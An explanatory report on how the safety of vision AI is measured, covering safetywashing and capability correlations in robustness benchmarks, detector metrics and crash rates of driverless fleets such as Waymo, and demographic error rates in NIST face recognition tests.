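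Ren and colleagues accept the Brier score for comparing calibration techniques on a single model, where accuracy hardly changes, but advise against using it to compare different models. That is good advice for measuring calibration alone, but the score's refinement term depends on more than accuracy. Suppose a third model is also right 70% of the time. It gives half its answers a confidence of 0.9 and gets 90% of those right, and gives the other half a confidence of 0.5 and gets 50% of those right. Its refinement term is (0.09 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.17, lower than Model A's 0.21 at the same accuracy, because its confidence shows which answers to trust. A model that gave every answer a confidence of 0.7 and was right 70% of the time would have a calibration error of 0, but its confidence would not help decide when to slow down.

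The low correlation for calibration error also depends on the dataset. Among chat models, it was 20.1% on a broad set of exam questions but 47.9% on questions about everyday physics, above the 40% limit for a low correlation.

### Safetywashing

Ren and colleagues use the word safetywashing, by analogy with greenwashing, for presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety. ImageNet-A makes this easy because its scores rise much faster than ordinary accuracy. In the 2020 comparison, they rose at least eight points for each point of ordinary accuracy. At that rate, a company that gained two points of ordinary accuracy by training a larger network could announce a gain of at least 16 points on a test of "natural adversarial examples" without doing any work on robustness.

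People can present capability gains as safety gains without meaning to. Besides public relations, Ren and colleagues mention researchers who describe ordinary work as safety work to win grants, and readers who assume that whatever a safety team publishes must be about safety. They also doubt that researchers will be careful when using a safety test that correlates with capability. Hendrycks and Dietterich's early work on image corruptions included a score that controlled for clean accuracy, but later papers moved towards measures more closely tied to capability. Ren and colleagues recommend that every new safety test be published with its correlation with capability, that test designers aim for a low correlation, and that developers claim a safety improvement only if safety has improved more than capability explains.

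Researchers can also use the correlation to choose problems. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a forum post about the same work, argues that safety researchers should work on the problems that remain or get worse as models become more capable, because those that shrink can be left to the people improving the models' capabilities.

### The result depends on which models are in the pool

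A reader of the post, shash42, objected that the correlation reflects the history of AI more than the properties of the test. More capable models tend to be newer, and newer models may have had more safety work, which would produce a positive correlation even if capability did not improve safety. A test's designers could also lower the correlation by including more models with safety techniques.

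The author posting as adamk largely agreed, replying that the correlations depend on the choice of models and capability tests, don't show causation, and may not hold for more capable models or new safety techniques. adamk recommended calculating them within a class of models trained with the same mix of techniques, and treated them as a starting point for finding out which problems will persist.

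Six invented models show how much the pool can matter. They come from three network designs, each trained lightly or strongly against attacks.

| Design | Training against attacks | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | light | 70% | 10% |
| Medium | light | 75% | 15% |
| Large | light | 80% | 20% |
| Small | strong | 58% | 30% |
| Medium | strong | 63% | 35% |
| Large | strong | 68% | 40% |

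The correlation between the two accuracies is 100% among the lightly trained models and also among the strongly trained ones. Among all six, every model's two ranks differ by three places, so the correlation is 1 − (6 × 54) / (6 × 35), or −54%. Someone who saw only the −54% might conclude that better network designs are easier to attack, but in this example they are harder to attack at either strength of training.

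Something similar seems to happen with real models. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) measured nine properties of 326 ImageNet classifiers, including ordinary, adversarially trained and vision-language models. Across these models, accuracy and adversarial robustness were positively correlated. The paper defined robustness as accuracy under two gradient-based attacks divided by clean accuracy, but this doesn't explain the change of sign, since dividing by clean accuracy puts accurate models at a disadvantage. The paper also compared 11 networks with their adversarially trained versions. Average accuracy fell from 82% to 74%, while the share of accuracy retained under attack rose from 12% to 52%. So adversarial training lowers accuracy in a given network, as the −41.8% suggests, but more accurate models are not generally less robust.

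The pool of models also affects results for other kinds of change. Hesse and colleagues compared 24 vision-language models with ordinary networks of the same design. The vision-language models were less accurate on ImageNet (74% compared with 81%), but they kept nearly all of that accuracy on sketches, silhouettes and other unusual renderings, while the ordinary networks kept 56% of theirs. A pool with many vision-language models will therefore show a weaker link between accuracy and performance on sketches than a pool with none.

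Calibration findings have also changed with the models. In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that the more accurate networks of the time were worse calibrated. In 2021, Minderer and colleagues found the opposite in newer networks. Hesse and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship between accuracy and calibration across the 326 models, which fits the 15.2%. But the calibration error of the vision-language models was more than seven times that of the matching ordinary networks.

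Restricting the calculation to one class of models, as adamk suggests, removes some of these problems. It wouldn't have helped with the gradient-based attack, where nearly all the models already belonged to one class and differed in how strongly they had been trained. A capabilities correlation is hard to interpret without a list of the models used to calculate it, and separate figures for each training method and strength would also help.

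### What high and low correlations leave open

A low correlation doesn't show that a test measures safety, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A test that gave each model a random score would have a correlation near 0 but would be worthless, and a test with very few images could have a low correlation only because its scores are noisy. If designers compete to publish low correlations, some will get them from noisy or meaningless tests.

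A high correlation has at least two possible explanations. More capable models may be safer in the respect being tested, as when a better pedestrian detector misses fewer people in fog. Or the test may measure ordinary ability instead of the property it is named after. adamk and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, but telling them apart requires evidence beyond the correlation, such as whether models with better scores on the test also fail less often in use.

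A model that scores higher on ImageNet-A recognises a larger number of difficult photographs, which benefits anyone choosing a model, whatever produced the gain. But the 97.9% figure undermines the idea that ImageNet-A measures a separate quality called adversarial robustness, or that a gain on it shows that a robustness technique worked.

A test can also be useful despite a correlation near 100%, because ranks don't show the size of a failure. Models rank in nearly the same order on ImageNetV2 as on ImageNet, so its capabilities correlation must be very high, but researchers who dropped it because of that would have missed the large fall in accuracy. The correlation is therefore more useful for deciding who deserves credit for an improvement than for choosing which tests a safety engineer should run.

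In the discussion of the forum post, another reader, nostalgebraist, pointed out that a company can exploit a test only if the score rises a lot with capability, and a correlation doesn't measure how much the score rises. adamk agreed that the spread of scores matters. If capable and less capable models all score within a point or two of each other, a safety technique that adds ten points will stand out even when the correlation is high.

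### Do tests of the same property agree?

An older method for checking psychological tests has two parts. Convergent validity means that tests of the same property give similar results, and discriminant validity means that tests of different properties give less similar results. The capabilities correlation, which compares a safety test with accuracy, checks only discriminant validity. A safety test that passes still needs to be compared with other tests of the same property, because its scores might differ from theirs as well as from accuracy.

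In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted both checks to AI. They collected results for 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety, and grouped the benchmarks by the property each was meant to measure. They then excluded eight, four because the leading models barely differed and four because formatting problems had distorted the rankings. Among the remaining 48, safety benchmarks in the same group often correlated only weakly, and some pairs for bias and for refusing harmful requests had correlations near or below zero. A benchmark's format predicted its agreement with others better than its subject did, especially when another language model graded the answers.

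They also found that BBQ, a benchmark of questions about social stereotypes, seems to belong in a different group. Companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias, but the models' ranking on it was closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests. Desai and colleagues point out that weak agreement between tests isn't always a fault, because a word such as "bias" can cover several real but separate problems.

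The study covers language models and text questions, so vision researchers can borrow its method but not its findings. The closest equivalent for vision is the comparison of 326 classifiers, in which robustness to deliberate alterations had no statistically significant correlation with robustness to corruptions such as blur, or with robustness to sketches and other renditions. By the standard of convergent validity, "robustness" is not a single property of a vision model, and readers can infer little about one kind of robustness from a developer's score on another.

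The altered pixels rarely fool people, so a model's resemblance to human vision might predict its resistance to attack. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, tested this on 118 vision models. They used scores from Brain-Score, a collection of 106 benchmarks. Some compare a network's internal activity with recordings from the visual cortex of primates, some compare its behaviour with people's, and the rest are engineering tests such as recognising objects at low contrast. They averaged each model's scores within each group and compared these averages with its robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

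The averages were weak predictors of robust accuracy. Similarity to brain recordings explained at most 13% of its variation, similarity to human behaviour 7.1%, and the engineering tests 27%. The behavioural figure was statistically significant only for the smallest of three perturbation budgets. The budgets ran from 0.25/255 to 1/255, so even the largest was a quarter of RobustBench's usual limit for ImageNet. Hoak and colleagues kept them small so that models without special training would still differ. With perturbations this small, much of a model's robust accuracy may be its clean accuracy, which could account for part of the engineering tests' result.

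Some individual benchmarks did much better than the averages. The six with the strongest positive correlations all concern texture and shape. Several use pictures in which the two conflict, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, and record whether the model answers "cat" or "elephant". With 106 benchmarks and three budgets, a few strong correlations would appear by chance, but six on the same subject would be unlikely. The six results are not all independent, though, because some come from the same set of images or recordings.

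Hesse and colleagues also found that models that rely more on shape tend to be more robust to attack. Adversarial training may explain much of this, since in their 11 matched networks it raised the share of decisions based on shape from 29% to 72%. If adversarial training increases both reliance on shape and robustness, training a model to rely on shape by some other method might not make it more robust.

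## From recognition errors to crashes: measuring safety in driving

Safety depends on the whole car, so researchers measure it in simulators, on test tracks and on public roads, as well as by scoring the detector itself.

### From a missed pedestrian to a collision

*On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical chain of components in a self-driving car. A detector draws boxes around the road users in each scan from a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. A tracker links the boxes that seem to belong to the same object from one scan to the next, and estimates the object's speed from its change in position. A planner uses the tracked objects to choose points for the car to drive through, and a controller turns those points into steering, acceleration and braking.

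The tracker can cancel a detector's mistake or make it worse. In this system, the tracker passes an object to the planner only after following it for four scans in a row. This stops the car from braking for a false detection that appears in a single scan, but it also delays the response to real pedestrians. If the detector finds a pedestrian in three scans and misses the fourth, the count starts again. At 20 scans a second, the restart delays the response by 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 metres. The delay hardly matters if the pedestrian is 60 metres away, but if the car brakes at 7 m/s² and would otherwise have stopped just short of the pedestrian, it hits them at about 22 km/h.

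Small errors in position can also cause large errors in estimated speed. The tracker computes speed from an object's last two positions, so at 20 scans a second, a box that is 10 centimetres out of place changes the estimate by 2 metres per second, which is faster than most people walk. A person standing at the kerb could then seem to be stepping into the road. Other parts of the car may make recognition errors less dangerous. A second sensor may detect a pedestrian the first one missed, and a planner that slows down near crossings leaves more time to correct a mistake.

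Even perfect recognition wouldn't guarantee safe driving. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulated traffic test of the planner in Autoware Universe, an open-source driving program. The simulator gave the planner the true state of every traffic light and surrounding object, so recognition errors could not cause crashes. In about 6,000 test runs, the planner crashed 4.16 times per 1,000 miles, roughly 2,000 times the rate given for an average human driver. The ratio depends on how realistic the simulated traffic is.

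The same detector can also lead to different braking depending on which parts of the image it processes. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) compares systems that share a camera and a detector but differ in this choice. The proposed system tests its planner with hypothetical objects to find where an unseen object would matter. On 155 simulated routes, each run with three random seeds, unnecessary hard braking was less frequent with this system than with any other camera-based system, and it missed significantly fewer necessary stops than two of them. The researchers present these results as evidence about braking behaviour, not driving safety.

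### Weighting errors by danger

Several newer measures give more weight to the objects the car might hit. The oldest basis for such a weight, from 1972, is time to collision, the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the car is closing in on it. A car moving at 10 metres per second towards a person standing 20 metres ahead has two seconds before it hits them. The time to brake, meaning the time left before the car must start braking, is shorter. Braking at 7 m/s², the car needs 7.1 metres to stop, so it must start within 1.3 seconds. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* points out that braking distance can itself serve as the threshold, since anyone closer than that is critical, while a measure in seconds needs a separately chosen cut-off.

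*Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) combines three quantities for each object: its present distance, the closest it and the car will come to each other, and the time until then. *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024) explains how these become a single weight, κ, that enters into recall and precision. In simplified form,

safety-weighted recall = Σ κ over the objects found / Σ κ over all objects.

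Suppose a street has one pedestrian in the car's path, with a weight of 0.9, and nine parked cars with weights of 0.1 each. A detector that misses any one of these ten objects has an ordinary recall of 90%. Its weighted recall is 50% if it misses the pedestrian and 94% if it misses a parked car. Weighted precision penalises a false detection in the car's path more than one on the pavement, because only the first is likely to make the car brake. These results depend on how the designers chose to combine distance, course and time into weights.

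*Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) scores a detector by how much its errors change a planner's output. The method compares the output for the detector's boxes with the output for the objects' true positions. People without special training agreed with this score significantly more often than with standard detection scores, but their agreement is not evidence about crashes. The score also reflects the planner's faults, so a detector isn't penalized for missing a pedestrian the planner would have ignored.

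### Do weighted scores predict driving better?

Schreier and colleagues tested several of these ideas by putting 16 lidar detectors into the same simulated car and leaving everything else unchanged. The detectors came from eight network designs, each saved after 36 and after 72 hours of training. With each detector, the car drove 36 busy urban routes of about 1.5 kilometres. The team compared the detectors' scores with the number of collisions and a driving score that combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations.

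| Detector score | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| Average precision, nearer objects weighted more | below 0.805 | 0.955 |
| nuScenes detection score | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| Average change in planned path | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| Change in end point of planned path | 0.703 | 0.653 |

(The table leaves out the signs of the correlations. The nuScenes score matches boxes by the distance between their centres instead of their overlap, and adds errors in position, size, heading and speed.)

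Weighting by distance best predicted collisions, probably because many collisions involve someone directly in front of the car. It predicted the driving score less well, since it favours cautious systems that complete less of their routes. The planner-based scores were worse than ordinary average precision at predicting both, which is a strong reason not to rely on them alone.

The ranking is uncertain. With 16 detectors, a correlation of 0.903 is compatible with a true value from about 0.74 to 0.97, and the two versions of each design are not fully independent. All the cars used the same planner, and another planner might rely on other details of the detector's output. The strong result for ordinary average precision supports using it for rough comparisons, especially as it takes about four minutes to compute, while the simulated drives take three days per detector.

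Measures of whole driving programs differ more in how well they predict driving. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared scores computed on recorded drives with results in a simulator where the program's actions change what happens next. The distance between a program's planned path and a reference path had no significant correlation with simulated driving (−0.36). UniAD had one of the smallest path errors but the second-worst driving score. A newer measure from the NAVSIM benchmark plays each planned path forward for a few seconds and checks it for collisions and other faults. Its rank correlation with simulated driving was 0.90, but across only eight programs.

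### Braking tests on a track

A track test includes the car's real sensors and brakes. Many ordinary cars now have pedestrian automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes if the driver doesn't react to someone in the way. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, added a night test in 2022. IIHS reported in *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022) that only four of the first 23 vehicles tested earned the top rating, and that more than half earned a basic score or no credit.

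Crash records show why these systems need separate tests in the dark. The systems reduce pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but have a negligible effect on dark roads, according to IIHS research summarised by Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade publication.

Performance at night has improved since then. The American motoring association AAA drove cars at 25 mph on a closed course towards a robotic adult dummy crossing in front of them, by day and by night. In 2025 the cars avoided 60% of collisions at night, compared with none in AAA's 2019 test (Carrier Management, 2025). These figures describe whole vehicles, so they don't show how much of the gain came from better recognition. When AAA dressed the dummy in the high-visibility clothing that roadside workers wear, results at night ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection, according to AASHTO Journal.

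*A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025) tested for IIHS how clothing and street lighting affect braking in three 2023 models, which Automotive Dive lists as the Honda CR-V, the Mazda CX-5 and the Subaru Forester. The Subaru avoided hitting the dummy in every run but one, in which the dummy wore reflective strips, the light on the road was 10 lux, and the car slowed by more than 80%. The Mazda slowed less when the road was better lit and the dummy wore white (Claims Journal, 2025). Light and reflective clothing help human drivers see people, so a developer might reasonably leave them out of a test of difficult conditions and miss the problem. Three cars are too few to show how common the problem is.

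### Crash rates of driverless fleets

Driverless taxis face a wider range of situations than the few staged in track tests. Waymo, a sister company of Google, is the only operator that publishes data on enough miles for a detailed comparison with human drivers. According to Waymo, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The table shows how many of its vehicles were in crashes per million miles, regardless of who was at fault.

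| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

The 95% reduction in serious crashes is based on about three crashes, compared with 58 expected from the benchmark. If the benchmark is exact, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 85% to 99% because of chance alone. The reduction in crashes with any reported injury is based on about 183 crashes, so its range is narrower, from 79% to 85%. Waymo's cars injured pedestrians in seven crashes, compared with about 93 expected.

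The human benchmark comes from police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles on non-freeway roads in the same areas, weighted towards the places where Waymo drives most. Because people don't report every crash, Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes are missing from police records. Without that correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles and the reduction would be 74%, so the correction increases the reduction but doesn't account for most of it. Waymo doesn't correct the other three outcomes for underreporting.

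A separate IIHS study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), used the crash reports that operators filed with the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, for 2021 to 2024. Operators had to report even trivial contacts, so the researchers judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Waymo filed 372 reports for about 50 million driverless miles, or 7.4 per million miles, which is almost twice the human rate of 4.06 police-reported crashes. But only 64 of the 372 seemed serious enough for a police report, which gives 1.28 per million miles, 68% below the human rate. The ratios in the table compare Waymo's rate with that of human drivers, again without freeways.

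| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Rate ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Waymo car hit another from behind | 2 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind | 13 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Pedestrian involved | 1 | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) |
| Cyclist involved | 3 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

The overall reduction is well established, at least for the places and years in the study. It ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human rate, based on a small sample. One crash is too few to confirm the large reduction in pedestrian injuries, because Waymo's true rate could be far below the human rate or well above it. Teoh and colleagues also relied on Waymo for the number of miles driven.

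Other operators publish little or no mileage data and report in different ways, so Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) concludes that there is no common measure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compares types of crashes instead, which doesn't require mileage but can't show how often driverless cars crash. Across all operators, single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes.

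Jang also found that the federal data can mislead researchers. Waymo enters "None" as the operator of a driverless car, but its former competitor Cruise entered a remote operator, so a search for only "None" returns 455 Waymo crashes and one other. Tow-truck records can mislead too. Companies had only their own car towed in 791 crashes, compared with 159 in which only the other vehicle was towed. Since the driverless car is usually standing still when another vehicle hits it, Jang attributes this difference to companies collecting cars that can't resume driving, whatever the damage.

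### Criticisms and replies

The best-known criticism, *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026), appeared in January 2026 and quotes several independent researchers who consider the evidence insufficient. One of them, Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, points out that the cars often drive empty, so fewer people can get hurt. Waymo's cars still drive nearly half their miles in California without a passenger, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). In Jang's data, someone was injured in 14% of crashes for empty driverless cars, compared with 44% for occupied driverless cars and 66% for human drivers. Empty cars account for about 42% of the difference in severity between driverless cars' crashes and human drivers' crashes.

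Empty seats make Waymo's injury figures look somewhat better than they should, but they can't explain an 82% drop in crashes where an airbag went off. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as injuries.

Henry Liu of the University of Michigan objects that Waymo has driven mostly on slow city streets. The benchmarks partly address this by excluding freeways, though IIHS couldn't match speed limits on the remaining roads. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS study happened where the limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. Because they exclude freeways, these comparisons also don't measure freeway safety. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after repeated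 incidents in construction zones, and the company paused freeway rides nationwide (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

Researchers also disagree about which human drivers to compare with. The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, and Teoh and colleagues warn that beating it doesn't make a fleet "safe". A stricter comparison uses only people driving newer cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Bodily-injury claims were 92% lower than for all human-driven vehicles and 90% lower than for the latest models, so the age of the cars made little difference to the result.

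A report from Hunter College and the group Open Plans compared Waymo with professional drivers and got the opposite result. It estimated that Waymo's rate of crashes involving death or serious injury was 1.5 times that of New York's ride-hail drivers. The newsletter Changing Lanes replies that a single incident accounts for a third of the report's case. If the rate is based on three crashes, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 4.4, which is too wide a range to show whose rate is higher.

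Koopman and Liu also object to combining results from different versions of the software. An update could make the cars more dangerous overnight, and Koopman suggests that companies "reset the odometer" after a major one. Waymo replies that studies of earlier safety technology also pooled versions, that splitting the data makes the results less certain, and that it tests every release before use. Pooling is reasonable for judging the fleet's past record, but with hundreds of millions of miles already counted, the effect of a bad new release would take some time to show in the combined results.

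### How many miles it takes to compare deaths

Deaths are so rare that a fleet can drive for years without showing whether it causes fewer of them. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation worked out the mileage in 2016, using the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If deaths occur independently at a rate λ per mile, the chance of none in m miles is e^(−λm). To be 95% confident that a fleet's rate is no higher than λ, its death-free record must be so long that a fleet with rate λ would have only a 5% chance of matching it:

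e^(−λm) = 0.05, so m = −ln(0.05) / λ = 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

One death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two to about 578 million. Showing that a fleet is better takes even more miles. Just estimating its death rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. By contrast, with a benchmark of 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, about 14 million miles without a serious crash would be enough to show that a fleet is no worse.

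Waymo has driven 271.3 million miles, close to the 275 million, but not without deaths. By the time it had driven 127 million miles, its cars had been involved in two fatal crashes. Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, calculated a rate of one fatal crash per 63.5 million miles, worse than the American average of one death per 80 million miles. The Argument objects that this comparison mixes two ways of counting, because a crash with one death may involve several vehicles. If every vehicle in a fatal crash counts, human drivers average about 56 million miles per crash, slightly worse than Waymo. Koopman divides each death among the vehicles involved, which gives Waymo 0.47 deaths, or one per 270 million miles.

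Neither count is conclusive. Two crashes in 127 million miles are compatible with a true rate anywhere from one in 18 million miles to one in 525 million. Waymo acknowledges that it hasn't driven far enough to draw a conclusion about deaths alone, and Koopman estimates that a clear comparison needs about 2 billion miles. The injury and airbag data still make a lower death rate likely, unless the rare fatal crashes are unlike those that cause injuries.

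These figures also show how long it would take to accumulate enough miles if the count restarted with each software version. Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million miles through March 2026, so its fleet drove about 50 million in the following three months. At that pace, a version would have to run unchanged for about 16 months to reach 275 million miles.

### Why a lower crash rate isn't a measure of vision

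If Waymo's crash rate falls next year, the cause could be better recognition of pedestrians, but it could also be a new lidar, a more cautious planner, better maps or more help from staff. The cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), and a map can show a crossing before any camera detects it.

The choice of routes alone can change a fleet's crash rate. Waymo has 0.86 injury crashes per million miles in Los Angeles and 0.52 in Austin. A fleet that drove half its miles in each city would average 0.69. If it moved to one fifth in Los Angeles and four fifths in Austin, its average would fall by 15% to 0.59, with the same cars and software. Comparing each city with its own human benchmark reduces this problem, but it can't correct for differences that the human data don't record. For instance, Waymo can't adjust for night driving because it has no annual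 data on human mileage by time of day.

Remote assistance is harder to account for. Staff can give a car information about a confusing scene, and Missy Cummings of George Mason University argues that nobody can judge the car's safety without knowing how much the staff help. Waymo answers that an outside auditor found its programme in line with industry best practice. The audit is relevant to how well the company runs the programme, but it doesn't show how many crashes the staff prevent. Passengers may not need to know this, since the staff are part of the service, but anyone using the crash rate to test the software does, because more staff per car could lower the rate and be mistaken for better vision.

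The comparison with humans has the same limitation. A driverless car doesn't drink or look at a phone, so it could have fewer crashes than human drivers even if it recognised pedestrians less reliably than an attentive person does. To isolate vision's contribution, a company would have to change only the detector and keep the planner, other sensors, maps and routes the same, as Schreier and colleagues did in simulation. On public roads, crashes are so rare that such a trial would need millions of miles with each detector.

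## Error rates by group and by site in face recognition and medical imaging

A vision model's overall accuracy can hide differences between groups of people and between sites. Face recognition programs make more mistakes with some groups than with others, and a model that reads X-rays well at one hospital may do worse at another.

### Two kinds of error and the worst-off group

A face recognition system computes a similarity score for two photographs and treats the faces as the same person if the score reaches a set threshold. The false match rate is the share of pairs of photographs showing different people that score at or above the threshold. On a phone, a false match lets a stranger in. The false non-match rate is the share of pairs showing the same person that score below the threshold, an error that locks the phone's owner out. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases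 false non-matches.

Testers can compute either rate separately for each group of people. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy for the group where the system does worst:

worst-group accuracy = min over groups g of accuracy(g).

Suppose a developer tests a system on 5,000 people from each of two groups, before and after an update.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in group A | 200 (4%) | 75 (1.5%) |
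| Errors in group B | 400 (8%) | 225 (4.5%) |
| Overall error | 6% | 3% |
| Ratio of B's error rate to A's | 2 | 3 |
| Gap between the two rates | 4 points | 3 points |
| Worst-group accuracy | 92% | 95.5% |

The update halves the overall error and reduces errors for both groups. The gap narrows, but the ratio grows from 2 to 3 because group A's errors fell by a larger share. It would therefore be accurate to report either that the disparity shrank or that it grew. The gap is the better guide to how much extra harm group B suffers, which here falls from 200 extra errors to 150. The ratio shows how unevenly the remaining errors are distributed, but it can become very large just because the better-off group's rate is close to zero. Publishing both groups' rates lets readers calculate both the gap and the ratio.

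### How NIST tests face recognition

The US standards institute NIST runs the main public test, the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation. Developers submit finished software, and NIST runs it on photographs that it keeps private, so nobody can train a model on the test images as they can with ImageNet. The evaluation runs continuously, but NIST accepts at most one submission from each developer every four months (NIST, 2016), which limits how far a company can tune its software by trial and error.

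NIST's face recognition evaluation includes a one-to-one test, which checks whether two photographs show the same person, and a one-to-many test, which searches for a face in a gallery of enrolled photographs. By 2019, NIST required developers to show high accuracy on the one-to-one test before entering the one-to-many test (NIST, 2019). It has since set a minimum accuracy for new entrants to the one-to-many test (Singal, 2026).

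NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains how the one-to-one test measures differences between groups. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that its overall false match rate is 0.00003, or about 1 in 33,000. It then applies that threshold to everyone, because a real system usually can't adjust its threshold to the person in the photograph. To get each group's false match rate, NIST compares only pairs of people of the same sex, age group and region of birth, because an elderly man and a young woman from another continent, for example, would be too easy to tell apart. With two sexes, five age groups and five regions, each algorithm has 50 false match rates.

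This design measures both capability and disparity. NIST fixes the overall false match rate, so a more capable algorithm misses fewer true matches. The spread of the 50 rates shows how evenly false matches are distributed.

NIST summarises the spread between groups in several ways, and the results can differ widely. Suppose three groups have a false match rate of 1 in 100,000 and a fourth has 1 in 1,000. The worst rate is 100 times the best, about 32 times the geometric mean of the four, and only about 4 times their ordinary average, because the worst group pulls that average up.

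### Accuracy since 2010

NIST (2018) reports that the best algorithm failed to find the right person in 5% of searches in 2010, 4% in 2014 and 0.2% in 2018. These searches had no score threshold, so a match counted even if its score was low. In the 2019 tests, for at least 5% of images, the algorithm often ranked the right person first, but with a score too low to separate true matches from false ones.

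A search that applies a threshold is harder. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that in NIST's 2024 results, NEC's algorithm missed only 0.15% of the people it should have found, at a setting that gave a false alarm in one of every 1,000 searches for people who weren't in the gallery. This figure isn't strictly comparable with the 2018 one, because the scoring rule differs and the galleries may too.

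Some of the apparent progress came from correcting the test. NIST (2021) dealt with unsuitable images, including profile views, tattoos of faces and faces on T-shirts, which lowered every algorithm's miss rate. Because NIST holds the images and the submitted software, it could rescore all the algorithms at once. A table assembled from published papers would have mixed old and corrected scores.

Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, calls the continued gains broad and durable, and lists very poor images, long-term ageing, children and injuries as the main remaining causes of error. Singal (2026), in *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening*, reports that the leading companies' scores have also moved closer together. As the algorithms become more similar in accuracy, comparing how evenly they perform becomes more useful to a buyer.

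### Differences between groups, 2019 to 2026

For *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), NIST tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. Most of the algorithms performed differently across groups. NIST reported that in one-to-one comparisons, false match rates for Asian and African American faces were often 10 to 100 times those for white faces. In searches of 1.6 million American mugshots, African American women had the highest rates of false positives. But the algorithms that had the smallest differences between groups in these searches were also among the most accurate, so developers didn't have to give up accuracy to reduce the disparity.

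Later results show the same pattern. Grother reports that an algorithm the company Innovatrics submitted in March 2023 falsely matched about 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35, 1 in 200 pairs of Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65. The highest rate is about 220 times the lowest, although the gap is only 1.4 percentage points.

NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, covers searches of a gallery of face photographs of 349,746 people. The search photographs show 654,431 people, some of whom are also in the gallery. NIST groups them by sex and by four regions of birth, which stand in for ethnicity. It sets each algorithm's threshold so that 0.2% of searches for East European women who aren't in the gallery wrongly return a match. With one algorithm, the rate for East Asian women was about 200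 times as high, or roughly 40%. With another, it was at most three times as high, or about 0.6%.

The make-up of the gallery affects these ratios. It contains 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 East European women, so a search for an East Asian woman has 3.4 times as many chances to hit someone similar as a search for an East European woman. Dividing by 3.4 reduces the 200-fold difference to about 60-fold. The same correction increases the difference for West African women, because the gallery contains only 10,675 of them. Their 19-fold difference in false alarms becomes a roughly 50-fold difference per comparison.

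*NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that these differences persisted in the one-to-one results of September 2026. NIST attributes the differences in false matches mainly to training data that lack diversity and to developers not training their algorithms to equalise the rates. Some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces, which supports this explanation and suggests that developers can fix much of the problem. NIST reports that some have done so since 2019.

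Miss rates differ much less between groups, and the differences depend more on the photograph. Poor lighting can leave dark skin underexposed, and a camera set at the wrong height captures tall people at an angle. Age is an important exception. Searches with a February 2024 Clearview AI algorithm failed for 15.5% of girls and 22.3% of boys whose gallery photographs were taken in their early teens, ten years before the search. Grother notes that some other algorithms did much better.

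### When a tiny error rate matters

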